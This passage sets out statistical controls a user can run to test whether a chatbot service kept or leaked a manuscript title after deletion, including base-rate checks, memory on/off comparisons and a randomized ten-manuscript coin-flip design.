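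The first control is to measure the title's base rate by submitting the same plot summary from a clean account, leaving out the title if the user had typed it. If the exact title appears in 3 of 200 replies, the match has a likelihood ratio of at most 67 in favor of leakage, though the 95% interval for the rate puts that upper limit anywhere from 23 to 196. If the chatbot offers ten titles at a time, the user should count replies that contain the exact title, because the original claim was also based on a whole reply.

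The second control is to compare runs in the user's own account with memory on and off. If the title keeps appearing with memory on and never with it off, the service has almost certainly stored the title, and the user can look for the entry and delete it. But this wouldn't show that the company had secretly kept the manuscript or trained on it.

A claim that deletion failed has to be tested with new files, because the user can no longer control what happened to the original one. The user could write ten short manuscripts and think of two equally suitable titles for each, then flip a coin to choose which title goes into the uploaded file and keep the other only on paper. The user would then delete the files, the chats and any related memories, and wait for the stated deletion period to pass. After that, the user would ask for a title for each plot many times and count how often each of the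 two appears.

If nothing remains, the uploaded title has no more than an even chance of being the more frequent one in each pair. The chance that it wins all ten is then at most

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. Using a single manuscript would not work, however many times the user repeated the request. One coin flip has only two outcomes, so the uploaded title could win half the time simply because the model happened to prefer it.
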